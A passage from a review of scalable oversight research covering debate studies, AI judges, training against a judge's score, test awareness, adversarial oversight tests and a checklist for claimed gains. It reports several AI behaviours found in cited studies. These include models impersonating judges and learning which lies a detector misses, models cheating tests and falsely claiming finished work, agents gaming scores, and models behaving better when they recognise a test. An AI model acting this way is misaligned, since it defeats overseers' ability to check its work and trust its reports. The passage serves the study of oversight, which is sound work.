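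They also suggest better stand-ins. One is sandwiching on harder material, where only specialists can judge the work. Another is research problems solved after the model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the outcome but the model doesn't. These would test the judgement calls that real research needs, though only on problems people have already solved.

### Models in place of people

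Many of the experiments use a small model as the judge and treat the result as evidence about people. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) gives some support for this. It had models and people score debate speeches, and some models agreed with the human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other, though strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. Even if a model and a person agree on which speech is better, a false argument might fool one and not the other.

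In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped the people but not most of the AI judges. However, the two groups started from very different levels of accuracy. Before the debate, people had 41% of their answers right, while the larger models had between 85% and 93% right, probably because they had seen the facts in training. Those models had little need of a debate because they already knew most of the answers.

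Carro and colleagues therefore also told AI judges to hold a false belief about the subject. After the debate, the accuracy of misinformed Claude Sonnet 4 judges fell from 13% to 8%, while that of misinformed Gemini 2.5 Pro judges rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the judge to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may just have been following those instructions.

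AI judges also differ from people when they work in groups. Pooling people's votes after a debate gave the best results in the study. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, the score rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, a gain that could be chance, and seven copies did no better than three. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a larger panel adds little.

The best argument for AI judges is that researchers can use them to try dozens of protocols for the price of one human study. They are therefore useful for choosing which protocols to test on people. But if a protocol has raised scores only with AI judges, researchers are still guessing about whether it would improve human oversight.

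### Training against the score

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers that nobody wrote to fool it, but a model's answers change when it is trained on the judge's verdicts. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained on a weak judge's verdicts soon learned to impersonate the judge. Some of FAR.AI's models learned which lies their detector missed.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that errors get harder to find even if the AI system has no wish to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. In an invented example, 1,000 research results contain 100 mistakes:

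| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that reviewers would catch | 90 | 9 |
| Mistakes that reviewers would miss | 10 | 10 |
| Share of mistakes that reviewers catch | 90% | 47% |

The work has improved from 100 mistakes to 19. But anyone who measured the reviewers beforehand would believe that they still catch nine in ten mistakes, when they now catch fewer than half.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have this problem more than human research does, because training optimises it more strongly for approval. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. They give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, where the model under test can read it. They also cite the developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7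 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch most such errors fairly easily, but harder tasks will make that more difficult.

The usual remedy is to withhold some tests from whatever is doing the optimising. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this in their later experiment, where agents trained models to be less deceptive, less sycophantic and so on. The agents never saw the test questions. They had to do well on three to five benchmarks at once, because a method that improved only one didn't generalise. The best methods were then tested on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and finally in an automated audit that had played no part in choosing them.

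These precautions worked fairly well. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had just rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its fault. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Luck can also inflate a score when nobody cheats. The agents' best result for each fault was the highest of roughly 150 results. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the top-scoring method would look about five points better than it really was. A human researcher who tries many settings and publishes the best one has the same problem. Scoring the best method again on new questions corrects for this.

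### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. The file name that mentions scheming is an obvious clue, but models can pick up much subtler ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small details that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

A model's awareness of being tested affects some oversight results more than others. It makes little difference when experimenters tell a debater to argue for the wrong answer, because the result doesn't depend on whether the debater would have chosen to lie. It matters a lot when they measure how honest a model is after training. Training might make the model more honest or better at spotting honesty tests, and either would raise the score. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that significantly increased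 the model's awareness of being evaluated, but this only excludes awareness they could detect.

The AI judge may also detect when it is being tested. It might check carefully in an experiment but less carefully when it reviews thousands of routine changes, though none of the work described here measured this.

More realistic tests solve part of the problem. Schwettmann recommends measuring behaviour on real user data, or with simulated users where researchers can't get real data. Real data lacks the artificial style of a test, but most of it is ordinary requests, and a model might behave badly only on rare, important ones.

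### When tests run out of room

Sandwiching, the design Bowman and colleagues used, runs short of suitable tasks as models improve. Chen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with benchmarks. They used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 90% on it, and they say researchers will have to choose benchmarks again as models improve.

The same trend limits what people can add to an AI judge. In the SPAR study that Jain led before founding Sampura, people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. That share can't be larger than the AI's error rate, so once an AI judge is right 97% of the time, adding people can raise accuracy by at most three percentage points. A study would need thousands of questions to measure part of such a gain reliably.

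People could still matter, because going from 97% to 98.5% accuracy halves the number of wrong verdicts, and the remaining errors could include the rare cases of sabotage that oversight most needs to catch. Researchers could report the share of remaining errors that a method removes, and use test sets that contain mostly hard or dangerous cases, though results from those test sets would apply only to such cases.

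*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a way to compare models without a full answer key. Models criticise each other's work, much as in debate, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the outcomes into a ranking. This could still work on questions that people can't answer themselves. But it depends on someone settling the disputes correctly, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve.

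### How much accuracy does a given cost buy?

In his 2024 post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that people too often treat oversight as something that either works or doesn't. He expects the more common difficulty to be a shortage of human time. People could work out whether any one action was good if they spent long enough on it, but an AI system takes far too many actions for that. A good oversight method gives more accurate verdicts for the same human time, or equally accurate ones for less.

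This is close to the 2016 view of the problem, and it changes what an experiment should measure. Suppose reviewers judge whether code changes are safe, with these invented results:

| Time per change | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 80% |
| 1 day | 92% | 92% |

A study with a five-minute limit would correctly report a gain of 15 points, and one that allowed a day would correctly report none. A developer also needs to know that people do better with an hour of unaided work than with five minutes using the method. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes for stories that take much longer to read, so their result applies to work under a short time limit.

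Shlegeris would like to see research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources put into it, especially when people check code for hidden flaws. He also asks how many verdicts training will need. If more capable models learn from fewer examples, developers could use a few very careful verdicts instead of many quick ones. Speed also matters, because an agent may have to wait for a review before continuing.

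His argument depends on dangerous systems not being too far ahead of people at first. He accepts that some actions would be too subtle to judge even with an AI project's whole budget, so judging them would be effectively impossible, not just expensive. A commenter who had worked on doubly-efficient debate called that method the purest case of the cost problem, since a person could settle the question by following instructions for long enough. Obfuscated arguments are harder because more time may not help the judge at all.

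### Testing against an opponent

Another proposal from Redwood Research staff is to have a team control the supervised side and try to get bad work approved. The experimenters can tell when the work is bad because they have a slower or better-informed check that the overseer can't use. They judge the oversight method by the worst work that still gets approved, rather than by its average accuracy.

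An ordinary sandwiching test shows whether people and a model get good results when the model behaves as it normally does, but not what the model could get past them if it tried. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study. The experimenters assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so the results describe typical cases rather than the worst a debater could do.

Adversarial tests have two other advantages. Developers can run them on the model they are about to use, with the kind of work they will use it for, so they don't have to extrapolate from weaker models. It also does no harm if the model knows it is being tested, because its task in the test is to fool the overseer.

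The test's obvious weakness is that a model with aims of its own might hold back its best strategies. Redwood's staff think developers can usually, but not always, train a model to show what it can do. The team also has to choose a kind of failure that the experimenters can check and that is about as hard to hide as the failure they are worried about. Finally, a method that survives has been shown to work only against that particular team. ARC's game of builder and breaker, which is played on paper, has the same limit.

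Little published work has followed this approach so far. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a small 2025 experiment, trained a model on a version of the party game Codenames with simulated overseers that had various flaws. It gave the model incentives of different strengths to work against the overseer. For particular flaws, oversight techniques could make training results about as good as those from a sound overseer, but they needed more computing. A word game is very different from code review, but it lets researchers choose exactly what is wrong with the overseer.

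### A checklist for claimed improvements

The table applies six questions to the finding by Carro and colleagues that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The question about the gap in capability between the overseer and the system matters most for methods meant for future systems. Engels and colleagues calculated that even oversight in several steps becomes less likely to succeed as this gap grows.

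| | What to ask | The debate result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | How accurate is the overseer without the method? | The same people answered before they read the debate |
| Gap | How much better is the supervised system at this task? | Presumably much better, as the judges weren't experts |
| Cost | What did the gain cost, and what would the same time or money have bought otherwise? | Up to about 600 words of reading per question; consultancy with the same number of rounds brought no gain |
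| Who judged | People or models, and did they already know the answers? | About 90 people recruited online, most of whom started with the wrong answer |
| Adversarial pressure | Did a person or a training process try to get wrong answers approved? | One debater argued for the false statement, but neither had trained to win |
| Transfer | Does the gain hold on questions, models and settings that played no part in developing the method? | Another group answered a related question after the debate and got 58.4% right, up from 50.6% before it, which could be chance |
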